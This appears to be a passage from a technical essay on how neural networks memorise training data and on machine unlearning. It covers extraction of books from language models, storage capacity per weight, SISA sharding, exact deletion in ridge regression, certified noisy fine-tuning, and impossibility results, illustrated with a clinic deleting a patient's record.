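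For large language models, the usual test is to supply a passage from the training data and see whether the model continues it word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied a version of this test to 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, counting anything above 0.1% as a success. This threshold is demanding, because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 with a probability of only 0.5%. By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. From the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the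 book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, also recovered a few nearly complete books from a commercial model, though most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

Exact matching can miss stored text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that the model would never reproduce exactly under the sampling rule used, but would reproduce with at most five small changes 86% of the time.

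A match can also mislead, because a good model will sometimes guess a short continuation that it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing Wikipedia text from a model's training data with similar text written after its training. The model reproduced 7.5% of 10-token continuations from the training text and 1.8% of those from the later text. Ordinary predictability therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation, but it could not explain the reproduction of a whole novel.

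### How much a network can hold

A network's weights can't carry more information about the training data than the number of bits used to store them, usually 16 or 32 per weight. One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, it has 128 billion bits, or less than 0.009 bits per training token. Even if there were only two plausible ways to write each stretch of 100 tokens, there would be 2^(150 billion) possible training sets but only 2^(128 billion) possible settings of the weights. As with prompts and states, some training sets must therefore share the same weights.

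In practice, networks seem to store much less than this ceiling allows. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings. Each string consisted of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so writing one down takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random strings contain no grammar or facts, and a model can predict a particular one better than chance only by memorising some of it. If the trained model gives a string the probability p, anyone who has the model can encode the string in −log₂ p bits. The model has therefore memorised

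704 − (−log₂ p) bits

of it. For example, a string with a probability of 2^−100 takes 100 bits to encode with the model's help, so the model supplies the other 604.

The total over all strings rose with the size of the training set and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 35,000 complete strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. It averaged 3.51 bits when each weight was stored in 16 bits and 3.83 when each was stored in 32, so doubling the storage raised the limit only slightly.

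The figure depends on what the network stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 2 bits as a lower bound for an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. Morris and colleagues also treat their figure as a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

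For the model with 8 billion weights, 3.6 bits per weight gives

8 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits

29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

This is about one bit for every 520 tokens, enough for one yes-or-no answer per page of text. The exact capacity hardly matters, because even the full 16 bits per weight would allow only one bit for every 117 tokens. Such a model must have lost nearly everything that distinguished its training texts from other texts like them.

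Morris and colleagues saw signs of this loss in models trained on real text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on 19 million passages, a simple test of whether a passage was in the training data scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. With 171 million training passages, the test scored 0.55. Extrapolating from these results, they predict that the same test would do no better than guessing on an average passage from a modern model's training data. With enough training data, their models also reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had not been trained on.

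### Why a small average does not protect a record

These figures are averages, and a network does not divide its storage equally. Carlini and colleagues showed this when they compressed their network to 8 bits per weight, or 0.6 megabytes in total. That was about a third of the size of the compressed training text, so the network could not have held the whole text. It still gave the nine-digit number a higher probability than any other candidate. Storing such a number takes only 30 of the network's 4.8 million bits.

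A novel also takes little storage. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits at 8 bits per character. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B can store about 252 billion bits, so the uncompressed book would fill less than a hundred-thousandth of that capacity. The model could store hundreds of novels word for word and still hold almost nothing, on average, about each token of its training data. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), estimates of the share of training passages that language models memorise range from about 0.1% to 10%, but these are also averages and don't show whether a model contains a particular work.

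Repetition in the training data is one reason why a model retains some texts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested an open language model, Comma, by giving it the beginnings of texts from its training data. Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts if the text had occurred once in the data, and in 48.5% if it had occurred ten times or more. Only 26 texts had occurred that often, and for another model, OLMo 3, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.8%. Still, the effect of repetition helps to reconcile the books memorised by Llama with the results of Morris and colleagues, who had removed duplicates from their data. Personal details that appear only once may still be recoverable, since the nine-digit number also appeared only once.

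In a small network, even the average storage per training example can be large. If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight carries over to the image classifiers of Haim and colleagues, which had a different design, their 4.1 million weights could store about 15 million bits, more than the roughly 12 million that the 500 training images take up. At the same rate, a network with a million weights, trained on a clinic's 10,000 records, could store about 360 bits per record, which is plenty for Ana's age, diagnosis and dates of admission.

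A network can also store a passage that it will almost never produce. In their 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to produce 50-token passages from books in its training data, and compared these probabilities with those for passages from similar books outside the training data. For one book, even a probability of 10^−27 was too high to be explained by the text being predictable. Someone who could only sample the model's answers would need about 10^27 attempts, on average, to see such a passage once, but with the weights and a copy of the book they could compute its probability in a single run.

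## The case that forgetting is possible

A network can forget one record and stay useful, because the clinic can always retrain without Ana's record, however thoroughly the old network had memorised it. A clinic with a small network might retrain overnight, but a company with a large language model would have to repeat its whole training run each time new deletion requests came in. Researchers have found several ways to delete a record with less computation and still prove that it is gone.

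### Retraining one part of the model

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the retraining needed to delete a record by limiting in advance how far its influence can spread. Using their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the clinic might divide its 10,000 records at random into 20 shards of 500 and train a separate network on each. The networks never exchange weights or gradients, and they make each prediction by majority vote. Only one of them has trained on Ana's record. To delete it, the clinic retrains that network on the other 499 records in its shard, which takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining.

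The clinic can save more retraining time by dividing each shard into 50 slices of ten records. It trains first on one slice, then on two, and so on, and stores the weights before it adds each new slice. When Ana asks for deletion, it goes back to the weights stored just before it added her slice and repeats the training from there without her record. This takes very little time if her record is in the last slice, but saves no time if it is in the first. On average it saves about a third of the shard's retraining time. The resulting model has the same probability distribution as one produced by SISA training without Ana's record, so this is exact unlearning.

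Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards and 50 slices to delete eight records from a model of shopping habits 4.63 times faster than full retraining. They deleted 18 records from a classifier of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they deleted 39 images only 1.36 times faster, and the share of test images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

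The speed-up shrinks as requests accumulate because they land in different shards. Eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards on average, and 39 affect about 17. The accuracy loss on ImageNet occurs because each network gets only a twentieth of the images in each class. Starting from networks already trained on other images reduced the loss to about 2 points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover those images.

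Voting also makes the system less accurate on rare cases. Only one of the clinic's 20 networks could have memorised Ana's case, and the other 19 would usually outvote it when the next patient with her condition arrived. The clinic loses this accuracy even if nobody ever asks for deletion. It also has to choose SISA before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert a finished model such as Llama 3 405B to this scheme.

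### Deletion by subtraction

Some models need no retraining at all. *Ridge regression* fits a straight-line relationship and adds a penalty that keeps the weights small. With one feature x, one weight w and a penalty of 1, it predicts y as w × x and chooses the w that minimises the sum of the squared errors plus w². The solution is

w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + 1)

For the three records (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), the sum on top is 2 + 6 + 21 = 29 and the sum on the bottom is 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15, so w = 29/15. Deleting the third record means subtracting its 21 from the top and its 9 from the bottom, which leaves w = 8/6. Retraining on the first two records gives (2 + 6)/(1 + 4 + 1), which is also 8/6. If the sums are stored, the subtraction would take no longer for ten million records than for three.

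It works because each record adds a fixed amount to the sums, whatever the other records are. Gradient descent offers no such fixed amount to subtract. This is a matter of the training method as well as the model. One can also apply the deletion directly to the weight:

new w = w + x × (x × w − y) / (remaining sum of x² + 1)

For the third record, this takes 29/15 to 8/6, as it should. But suppose someone trains the same model by gradient descent from w = 0 and stops after one step, at w = 1.45. (The step size is 0.05, and the loss is half the quantity that ridge regression minimises.) The correction then gives 0.125, while one step of training on the first two records alone gives 0.4. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, measured the effect of stopping early on an older certified method that uses the same correction.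 After 1,000 training steps its ε was about 4,000, which guarantees nothing, and it became competitive only after 5,000 steps or more.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended exact subtraction from a single formula to a whole image classifier. They designed 544 filters for edges and colours by hand, without looking at any training images, and used ridge regression to predict an image's class from the filters' output. Their system chooses the strength of the ridge penalty by testing eight values on separate images. It then labels 44,000 unlabelled images itself and refits the model on them, doing this three times.

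The last two stages are hard to undo because removing one image might change which penalty is selected or flip a label, and a flipped label changes the next round. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid rerunning everything by calculating how far a deletion can move the scores. If an image's top class leads the runner-up by more than that, its label cannot change, so only the close cases need another check. In their tests of 2,400 deletion requests on three image collections, the result matched full retraining every time, up to rounding error. For a final layer fitted to 45,000 images, solving again from the stored sums was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining, whereas SISA was 4 to 14 times faster.

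The method also works when people choose what to delete after seeing the published model. Such choices can defeat exact methods that rely on randomness. For example, suppose a model uses randomly chosen training images as reference points, and the published version reveals which ones. If someone then deletes only other images, every reference point stays, whereas retraining would have drawn new ones. The hand-designed filters involve no random choices that could be exploited this way.

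But hand-designed filters don't classify images well. The system got 49% right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, while a network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained in the usual way got 92.7%. They reached 98% by replacing the filters with DINOv2, a public image network whose weights they left frozen. The guarantee then covers only the images used to fit the final layer, and the influence of the photographs used to train DINOv2 remains.

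This trade-off could suit the clinic. If it takes a public network that has never trained on its patients and fits only the last layer to their records, it can delete Ana's data from the model exactly and with very little computation. This doesn't help the company that trained the public network.

### What a copy of the old model reveals

The membership test described earlier could identify records that had been deleted exactly, once it had the old model as well as the new one. In the example with three records, deleting one lowers the sum of x × y by 21 and the sum of x² by 9. Anyone who saw the sums before and after could work out that the record was (3, 7) or (−3, −7).

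An attacker usually has the weights or the outputs, not the sums, but the change in the weights still depends on the features of the deleted records. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted a random tenth of each small model's data, and the attacker had to pick out the deleted records from a list of candidates. The attack scored up to 0.98 with batches of 250 deletions, and 0.9998 in a test with one deletion at a time. Publishing only the predicted class, without the model's score for each class, brought the attack close to chance on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

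Full retraining leaks the same information, since it produces the same new model. To hide Ana's request as well, the clinic would have to add random noise to what it publishes.

### Fine-tuning with noise

Noise is also the basis of certified methods for networks trained by gradient descent. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* gives one that works for any network, however its owner trained it. The owner first treats the weights θ as one long vector and, if its length is more than C0, shrinks it to C0. Then come T steps of training on the retained data:

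new θ = θ − γ × (clipped gradient + λθ) + noise

Here γ is the step size, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Clipping shrinks the gradient to a length of at most C1. The noise is an independent random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

This weakens the trace of Ana's record because the noise hides the difference between a network trained with her record and one trained without it. After the first shrinking, the two networks are at most 2C0 apart. Both then train on the same retained data, and because of the clipping, each step can push them apart by at most another 2γC1. The noise turns each network's position into a cloud of possible positions, which widens at every step. Once the clouds are much wider than the distance between their centres, they overlap almost completely. Very little can then be learned from the final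 weights about whether the network was trained with Ana's record, and further steps can't restore that information because none of them uses her record.

Without the penalty (λ = 0), the following amount of noise is enough for an (ε, δ) certificate:

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C0 + C1γT)² / (ε²T)

The bracket is half the greatest distance that could separate the two networks. Take ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, C0 = C1 = 1, T = 1,000 and γ = 1/T. Then

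σ² = 9 × 11.5 × (1 + 1)² / 1,000 ≈ 0.41

so σ is about 0.64 per weight at each step. The simplest alternative is to add noise once and stop. This requires σ² = 8C0² log(1.25/δ)/ε², which makes σ about 9.7.

Over 1,000 steps, the gradual method's noise on each weight builds up to 0.64 × √1,000, or about 20, which is twice the single dose. Training between doses is meant to repair some of the damage. In this example it can't repair much, because a clipped gradient moves the whole vector by at most 0.001 per step. The owner therefore has to continue ordinary training on the retained data after the noise stops. This extra training doesn't weaken the certificate, because it doesn't use Ana's record either.

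The noise damages large networks most, because noise on d weights has a total length of about σ√d. For a million weights, that is about 640 at every step, while the shrunken network has a length of at most 1. A larger C0 would leave more of the network intact, but the noise would grow too.

The experiments in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* therefore used small networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The task was to remove a random tenth of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noisy method and the ordinary training after it took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 12 when noise was added only once and 18 for retraining. Reaching 50%, the highest target, took 23, 25 and 30 passes respectively.

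It isn't clear how much the old network contributed to this head start. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps and then overtook retraining within about one pass. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* takes the quick recovery as a sign that some of the earlier training survived. But with the reported settings, γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, the penalty halves the weights at every step, so after 30 steps only about a billionth of each original weight is left. Any other influence from the earlier training must have come through the clipped gradients.

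When the method used a frozen public network with a small trainable part on top, it reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

### Making the noise less destructive

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, tried the method on larger networks. A small image transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% when the noisy steps began, and 300 steps of ordinary training did not restore it. They also proved that adding steps cannot solve the problem, because this kind of proof requires a minimum amount of noise per step for any number of steps T. A different algorithm or a better proof might require less.

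The certificate here compares the network with a retrained one that has gone through the same noisy steps, so it can be valid even if both networks are useless.

Dolgova and Stich also explain why such a certificate cannot ensure both accuracy and speed. The guarantee holds for any two starting points, including a network with random weights. Suppose T noisy steps from the clinic's trained network give a good network 95% of the time. With ε = 1, the same T steps from random weights can then fail at most e × 5%, or about 14%, of the time, plus a tiny allowance for δ. T therefore cannot be much smaller than the number of steps needed for retraining, because running those T steps from random weights would itself be a way to retrain.

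A weaker certificate avoids this problem. In practice, a network trained with Ana's record and one trained without it are much closer together than two arbitrary networks. Dolgova and Stich estimate this distance by training ten pairs of networks, one in each pair with the forget set and one without it, and use the estimate in place of the worst-case distance. They also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, leaving the rest of the network intact at each step. When they deleted a whole class from CIFAR-10, their method took 0.85 minutes and reached a test accuracy of 83.4%, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%. Several heuristic methods reached about 95%, so longer training would probably have improved the retrained network too. The certificate depends on the estimated distance, and a different kind of deletion needs a new estimate.

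The noise can also be reduced by fitting it to the record, since a record that barely affected training needs little noise to hide its effect. Benarroch and colleagues calculated the noise that each of 38,400 training points would require in a ridge regression that estimates depth in photographs. The median point needed one-eleventh of the noise required by a uniform level that covers every point. Ana's record might need more than most because her condition is rare. Each certificate applies to only one request, and the noise level reveals a little about the record. Benarroch and colleagues have no such certificates for deep networks, where a record's effect on training is much harder to bound.

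### Certificates for the program as it runs

These proofs treat weights as exact real numbers, but the clinic would release numbers that a computer has rounded. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, show that rounding can matter after many deletions. Each subtraction from a stored sum may introduce a rounding error, so the stored sums slowly drift from the true sums of the retained data. Weights that fit the stored sums perfectly may still be too far from the weights that retraining would give. In a stress test, a check against the stored sums passed nearly all the models that should have failed.

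Zhao and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the distance between the released weights and the retrained ones, without retraining. The three-record example shows how. After the deletion, the true weight solves 6 × w = 8. Suppose the program releases w = 1.33. The mismatch is 8 − 6 × 1.33 = 0.02. Multiplying by a rough inverse of 6, say 0.17, turns it into an estimated error of 0.0034. Since 0.17 × 6 is 1.02 and not 1, the inverse is off by 0.02, and the true error is at most

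0.0034 / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.0035

The actual error is about 0.0033. The full method does this with large matrices, rounds every bound up, and keeps a running upper bound on how far the stored sums may have drifted. It passed none of the bad models in the stress test.

It also worked on a final layer with 3,073 features on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Zhao and colleagues checked 21 versions, each in about a second, and all of them passed. Results for four published unlearning methods were mixed. One kept all 15 of its certificates. Another, which deletes links from graphs, did not meet the tolerance set in advance, and its models typically differed from the retrained ones by 8.9%. In one test, BF16, a common 16-bit number format, was too imprecise for any model stored in it to meet the tolerance, but another 16-bit format was precise enough.

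So far, the method that tracks drift across deletions works only for final layers of moderate size. It is a check for the clinic's own engineers, who know what the program did, but it would not convince an outsider who distrusts them.

### Removing a record and removing a fact

Critics of this line of work object to retraining as the standard because a retrained model may still produce what someone wanted removed, as with Spiderman. Bogen and colleagues point out that even if a developer deletes every document containing a phone number, the model may still generate it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. They also tested CommonCanvas, an image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him, although he appeared in its training data only in personal photographs.

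A user can also supply the missing information. Someone might give the clinic's retrained network Ana's age, address and other details, and the network could infer her condition from similar patients. With a language model, the user can state the deleted fact in the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if nothing had been deleted.

Deciding what belongs in the forget set can also be hard. To remove Spiderman, a developer would delete the film stills and the comics, but perhaps not holiday photos of children in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue might work, but the model would also lose much else that it needs.

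Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, conclude that researchers should stop aiming at the retrained model. In their test on ImageNet, retraining reduced accuracy on the forgotten images from 84% to 33%, so the new network still named a third of them correctly. They also had each network give a list of possible labels, long enough to contain the right one about 95% of the time. On the forgotten images, the lists missed the right label at a rate of 0.06 before retraining and 0.08 after it. (This is weaker evidence than the 33%, because a list can contain the right label just by being long.)

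They would rather have guarantees about what a model produces. The developer chooses a test of whether an output is acceptable, and the model must satisfy

Pr[acceptable output, on retained data] ≥ 1 − α

Pr[unacceptable output, on forgotten data] ≥ β

"Unacceptable" here means that the model fails at tasks it should no longer be able to do, such as naming a forgotten face. A similar guarantee could be that a model reveals private information in at most 1% of its answers. The developer can meet it either by changing the weights or by adding a filter. Alkhatib and colleagues would prefer a model that was trained on someone's data but provably does not reveal it over one that was never trained on the data but might still reveal it.

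They also argue that networks with similar weights can behave differently. In five image networks, they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights, which changed the weights by at most 2% overall but cut accuracy by between 12 and 82 percentage points. A third objection is that a developer can forge the record of a training run, but this affects whether outsiders can be sure the network has forgotten, not whether it has.

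An (ε, δ) certificate compares probabilities, not distances, so the point about similar weights, though right, does not affect it. The certificate covers any behaviour of a network, because that behaviour is a property of the weights. If the reference network has a 1% chance of revealing Ana's condition, a network certified with ε = 1 has at most about a 2.7% chance, plus δ. Alkhatib and colleagues show a certified network that responds to different parts of an image than a retrained one does. But its certificate comes from noisy fine-tuning, where the reference is a retrained network with noise added, so the certified network may well behave differently from one retrained without that noise.

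The examples of Mickey Mouse and the phone number show that a network can still infer a fact after retraining, but not that any trace of the deleted record survives. What the retrained network can infer about Ana comes from her sisters, other patients and whatever the user types in, so it could have inferred as much if she had never been to the clinic.

Controlling a model's outputs can't replace deletion either. Bogen and colleagues warn that suppression, which can leave the information in the weights, would probably not satisfy a law requiring removal. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that data-protection rights mainly concern the processing of data. They therefore want separate work on stopping attackers from reconstructing training data from the weights.

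Their guarantee is also an average over a certain kind of input. A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 disclosures in a million answers, and someone seeking Ana's diagnosis will look for the prompts that produce them. Alkhatib and colleagues recognise this problem and point to statistical methods for inputs that differ from those used in testing.

If Ana wants the clinic's network to be unable to infer her condition at all, the clinic can ask her sisters for permission to delete their records too, then retrain the network without any of the three women's records. The clinic may also have to delete the records of other patients with similar histories, and each deletion removes information that would have helped it treat later patients.

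## The case that cheap forgetting is impossible

Apart from retraining, each method that provably deletes a record needs something besides the trained network and the record, such as saved weights, stored sums or the retained data. Someone who has downloaded a language model usually has none of these, and processing the training data again would be expensive even for the company that trained the model. Many methods for language models therefore use only the network and the forget set. Researchers have proved several limits on what such methods can achieve.

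### One model with two right answers

Radić and colleagues study *forget-only* unlearning, in which the deletion procedure receives only the trained model and the forget set. Suppose the clinic wants to predict which doses of a drug will work. Its model is a single number, the lowest dose at which any patient in the records responded, and it predicts a response at that dose and above. The model is 30 whether patients responded at 30, 40 and 90 milligrams or at 30, 80 and 90 milligrams.

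Now the patient who took 30 milligrams asks for deletion. Retraining would give 40 for the first set of records and 80 for the second. A forget-only procedure receives the same model and record in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

Choosing at random between 40 and 80 doesn't help much. At least one of them, say 80, comes out no more than half the time, so the procedure gives some other answer with a probability of at least 50%. Retraining on the second set of records should almost never give another answer. If noise makes it do so 1% of the time, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 50, and ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If it happens one time in a million, ε must be at least 13.1, and if it never happens, no finite ε is enough. When N sets of records share a model but need N different answers, the procedure has to divide its probability among all of them, and ε must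 be at least about ln N. (Radić and colleagues prove this for Rényi divergence, a related measure of closeness.)

The same thing happens with a median. The records −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and the records 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0. Deleting two zeros from each set changes the medians to −10 and 10. With a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, two datasets can produce the same model, but deleting a single record from each can leave the retrained models any distance apart.

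Some other models can be updated correctly without looking at the remaining records. If a model is the average of three records and its value is 5, the records add up to 15. Deleting a record of 9 leaves 6 for the other two, so the new average is 3, whatever their individual values. The theorem therefore depends on the learning method. It can't hold for every method, because the right answer can always be computed from a model that contains a copy of its training data.

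Nobody knows whether the theorem applies to large language models. The theorem requires that many training sets produce the same weights, and that deleting the same documents from two such sets and retraining would produce very different models. The first condition holds if the random choices in training are fixed, because a model's storage is limited. Nobody has shown that the second holds.

### Remembering more in order to forget

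A forget-only procedure can succeed if the model contains enough information to work out every answer the procedure might need. Radić and colleagues calculate this amount for the threshold model in the dose example. Suppose N possible doses are divided into n equal ranges, and each range contains one patient's dose, chosen at random. Specifying a dose within its range takes log₂(N/n) bits. The ordinary model is one such dose, so it carries log₂(N/n) bits about the records.

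Now suppose the clinic must be able to delete up to m patients at once. One request might remove the patient with the lowest effective dose, another the lowest two, and so on up to the lowest m. Each of these requests makes a different patient's dose the right answer, and that dose is not in the forget set. The model must therefore have contained all m of them:

information in the model ≥ m × log₂(N/n) bits

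With N = 2²⁰, n = 2¹⁰ and m = 100, the requirement is 1,000 bits, compared with 10 for the ordinary model. If the procedure may give a wrong answer 1% of the time, the requirement falls only to about 982 bits. If the clinic must be able to delete half of its 1,024 patients, the model needs 5,120 bits, half of all the information in the doses.

This model therefore has to store information about many other patients to be able to forget one on request. Unlike the memorised rare cases that improve accuracy, this extra information isn't needed for predictions. Keeping as little information as possible about patients is usually good for privacy, but it may leave a model unable to forget one of them without outside help.

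The extra information can be small. Consider ridge regression with a penalty of 1 and a separate weight for each medical condition. The records use +1 for patients who came back and −1 for those who did not, and the weight is

weight = (sum of the labels) / (number of patients + 1)

If half the patients came back and half did not, the weight is 0, whether there were two, four or six of them. After the clinic deletes one patient who came back, the weight should be −1/2, −1/4 or −1/6, respectively. The clinic can't calculate the new weight from the old one unless it also knows the number of patients. This is why deletion by subtraction works only for a clinic that has stored its sums. The clinic can keep them in a private file, so the published model doesn't have to include them.

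Radić and colleagues have not applied their bounds to modern networks. They also leave open whether a certified procedure could use what large networks already memorise. If so, it might be easier to delete data from a network that memorises more.

### Limits on storage outside the model

A private file also has to be large enough to handle any deletion request. An example from *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) can be retold with medicines. Exactly one of 1,001 medicines causes a certain reaction. A clinic's records show that one or two patients took each of the other 1,000 without harm, so its model names the remaining one. If a patient who took medicine 7 asks for deletion, medicine 7 becomes a suspect again only if nobody else took it. To respond correctly to any such request, the clinic has to know whether one patient or two took each medicine. The paper uses this to prove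 that the necessary storage grows in proportion to the number of medicines, even though the model itself is a single name.

In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) extend such bounds to many kinds of rule. They mostly study the simple task of telling whether any rule of a given kind still fits all the remaining records. For thresholds, storing two records is enough to keep track of every rule that fits, even as new records arrive. But if people may ask for any number of deletions, the storage must grow in proportion to the number of records, so the clinic can do little better than keep the whole dataset.

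The clinic can store less if the number of deletions is limited. Suppose the rules are flat boundaries between two classes in a space with d dimensions, and no such boundary fits the data. To handle one deletion, the clinic only has to store the records whose removal would make a boundary possible, and there are at most d + 2 of these. The number of records it must store rises steeply with the number of deletions, roughly as a power of d. The clinic could also give each patient a small file, called a ticket, to hand in with a deletion request. For thresholds, the tickets need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of records, but for some other rules tickets can't reduce storage much.

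These figures can't be compared directly with the 1,000 bits in the dose example. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (2026) reviews several memory bounds and warns that they treat errors differently and that their numbers are not interchangeable.

### Two models with one right answer

The order of training can also make deletion go wrong. Developers usually train a language model in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals of dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when two models are trained on the same data in different orders and someone then runs gradient ascent (gradient descent in reverse) on the forget set.

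A model with a single weight θ shows the problem. It starts at 0 and trains in two stages, each on one record. Each stage minimises

(θ − record)² + (θ − previous θ)²

so the new weight is halfway between the record and the old weight. If the records are 1.04 and then 1, the weight goes to 0.52 and then to 0.76. In the opposite order it goes to 0.5 and then to 0.77. To forget the record 1, both models should end at 0.52, which is what training on 1.04 alone would give.

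With a step size of 0.05, gradient ascent on the record 1 changes the weight as follows:

new θ = θ + 0.1 × (θ − 1)

Each step increases both the weight's distance from 1 and the gap between the two models by 10%. The gap starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.01 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 1.17, after 50 steps.

The general formula for linear regression has the same form:

gap after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ × gap at the start

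Here the gap is a list of differences, one for each weight, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves such a list unchanged. M is (2η/k) × XᵀX, where η is the step size and X is a table with one row for each of the k forgotten records. The gap grows exponentially in the directions that these records span and stays the same in all others. Yu and colleagues prove that, for data from continuous distributions, some of the initial gap almost surely lies in the growing directions. After enough steps, the two models' predictions are too far apart for both to be close to those of one retrained model.

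The condition "after enough steps" is important. In the example, the weights after seven steps are about 0.53 and 0.55, both close to the correct 0.52. After 50 steps they are about −27 and −26, much further from the correct value than from each other. Gradient ascent ruins a model if it runs long enough, so practitioners stop early, and the theorem doesn't rule out a good result at that point.

The theorem also covers only gradient ascent. Another procedure could in principle bring both models to the same result, since two different inputs can have the same output. But the example shows a problem for any procedure that doesn't know the order of training. A weight of 0.76 could also have come from training on 1 first and then on 1.02, in which case retraining without the 1 would give 0.51 instead of 0.52. The same model again has two right answers, though here they are close together.

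### The order of training in language models

To test whether order matters within a few steps, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Each model went through four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe questions. The refusals, about 4,500 examples, were the forget set. They came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept their order, so retraining without the refusals would have been the same in all four cases. The researchers then made one pass through the refusals with gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

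The results depended on the order of training. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. Across the five models and three methods, refusals learned last were the slowest to disappear in 13 of 15 cases. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, gradient ascent made refusals learned last slightly more likely. The effect on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied with the order by more than 20 percentage points in the two largest models.

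In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, the training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. Yu and colleagues taught the model two wordings of a harmful answer and one refusal for each of 40 questions, then removed one of the harmful wordings. Only that wording became less likely for four of the six possible orders, but the other harmful wording also became less likely for the remaining two.

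These experiments compare the models with one another, not with a retrained one, so they don't show how far any model was from the correct result. Most of the models also had only one run, because each took up to a day to train on four processors. Still, if one method produces such different results in models with the same data, it can't reliably match retraining in all of them.

Yu and colleagues say their claim does not cover methods that use the retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, or certified procedures with greater access to the model or data. It therefore does not apply to noisy fine-tuning, as in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*.

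### An attacker who kept the old model

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, borrowed from cryptography. An attacker chooses the training data, receives the trained model and then chooses what to delete. The clinic runs its deletion procedure, separately retrains a model without the deleted records, and gives the attacker both models in random order. The procedure achieves *computational unlearning* if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell which model is which noticeably better than by guessing.

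No deterministic procedure, one that makes no random choices, can pass this test if training is random. The attacker knows the procedure and has the old model, so he can run the deletion himself and see which of the two models matches his result. Suppose retraining is equally likely to produce any of eight models. The retrained model differs from the attacker's result seven times out of eight, and he then wins for certain. The rest of the time the two models are identical and he has to guess, so he wins 15 times out of 16. A neural network has so many possible random starting weights that he would practically always win.

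Learners without randomness can avoid this problem. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its records and labels a new case by the most similar ones. Deleting a record gives exactly the model that retraining without it would give, and the attacker learns nothing.

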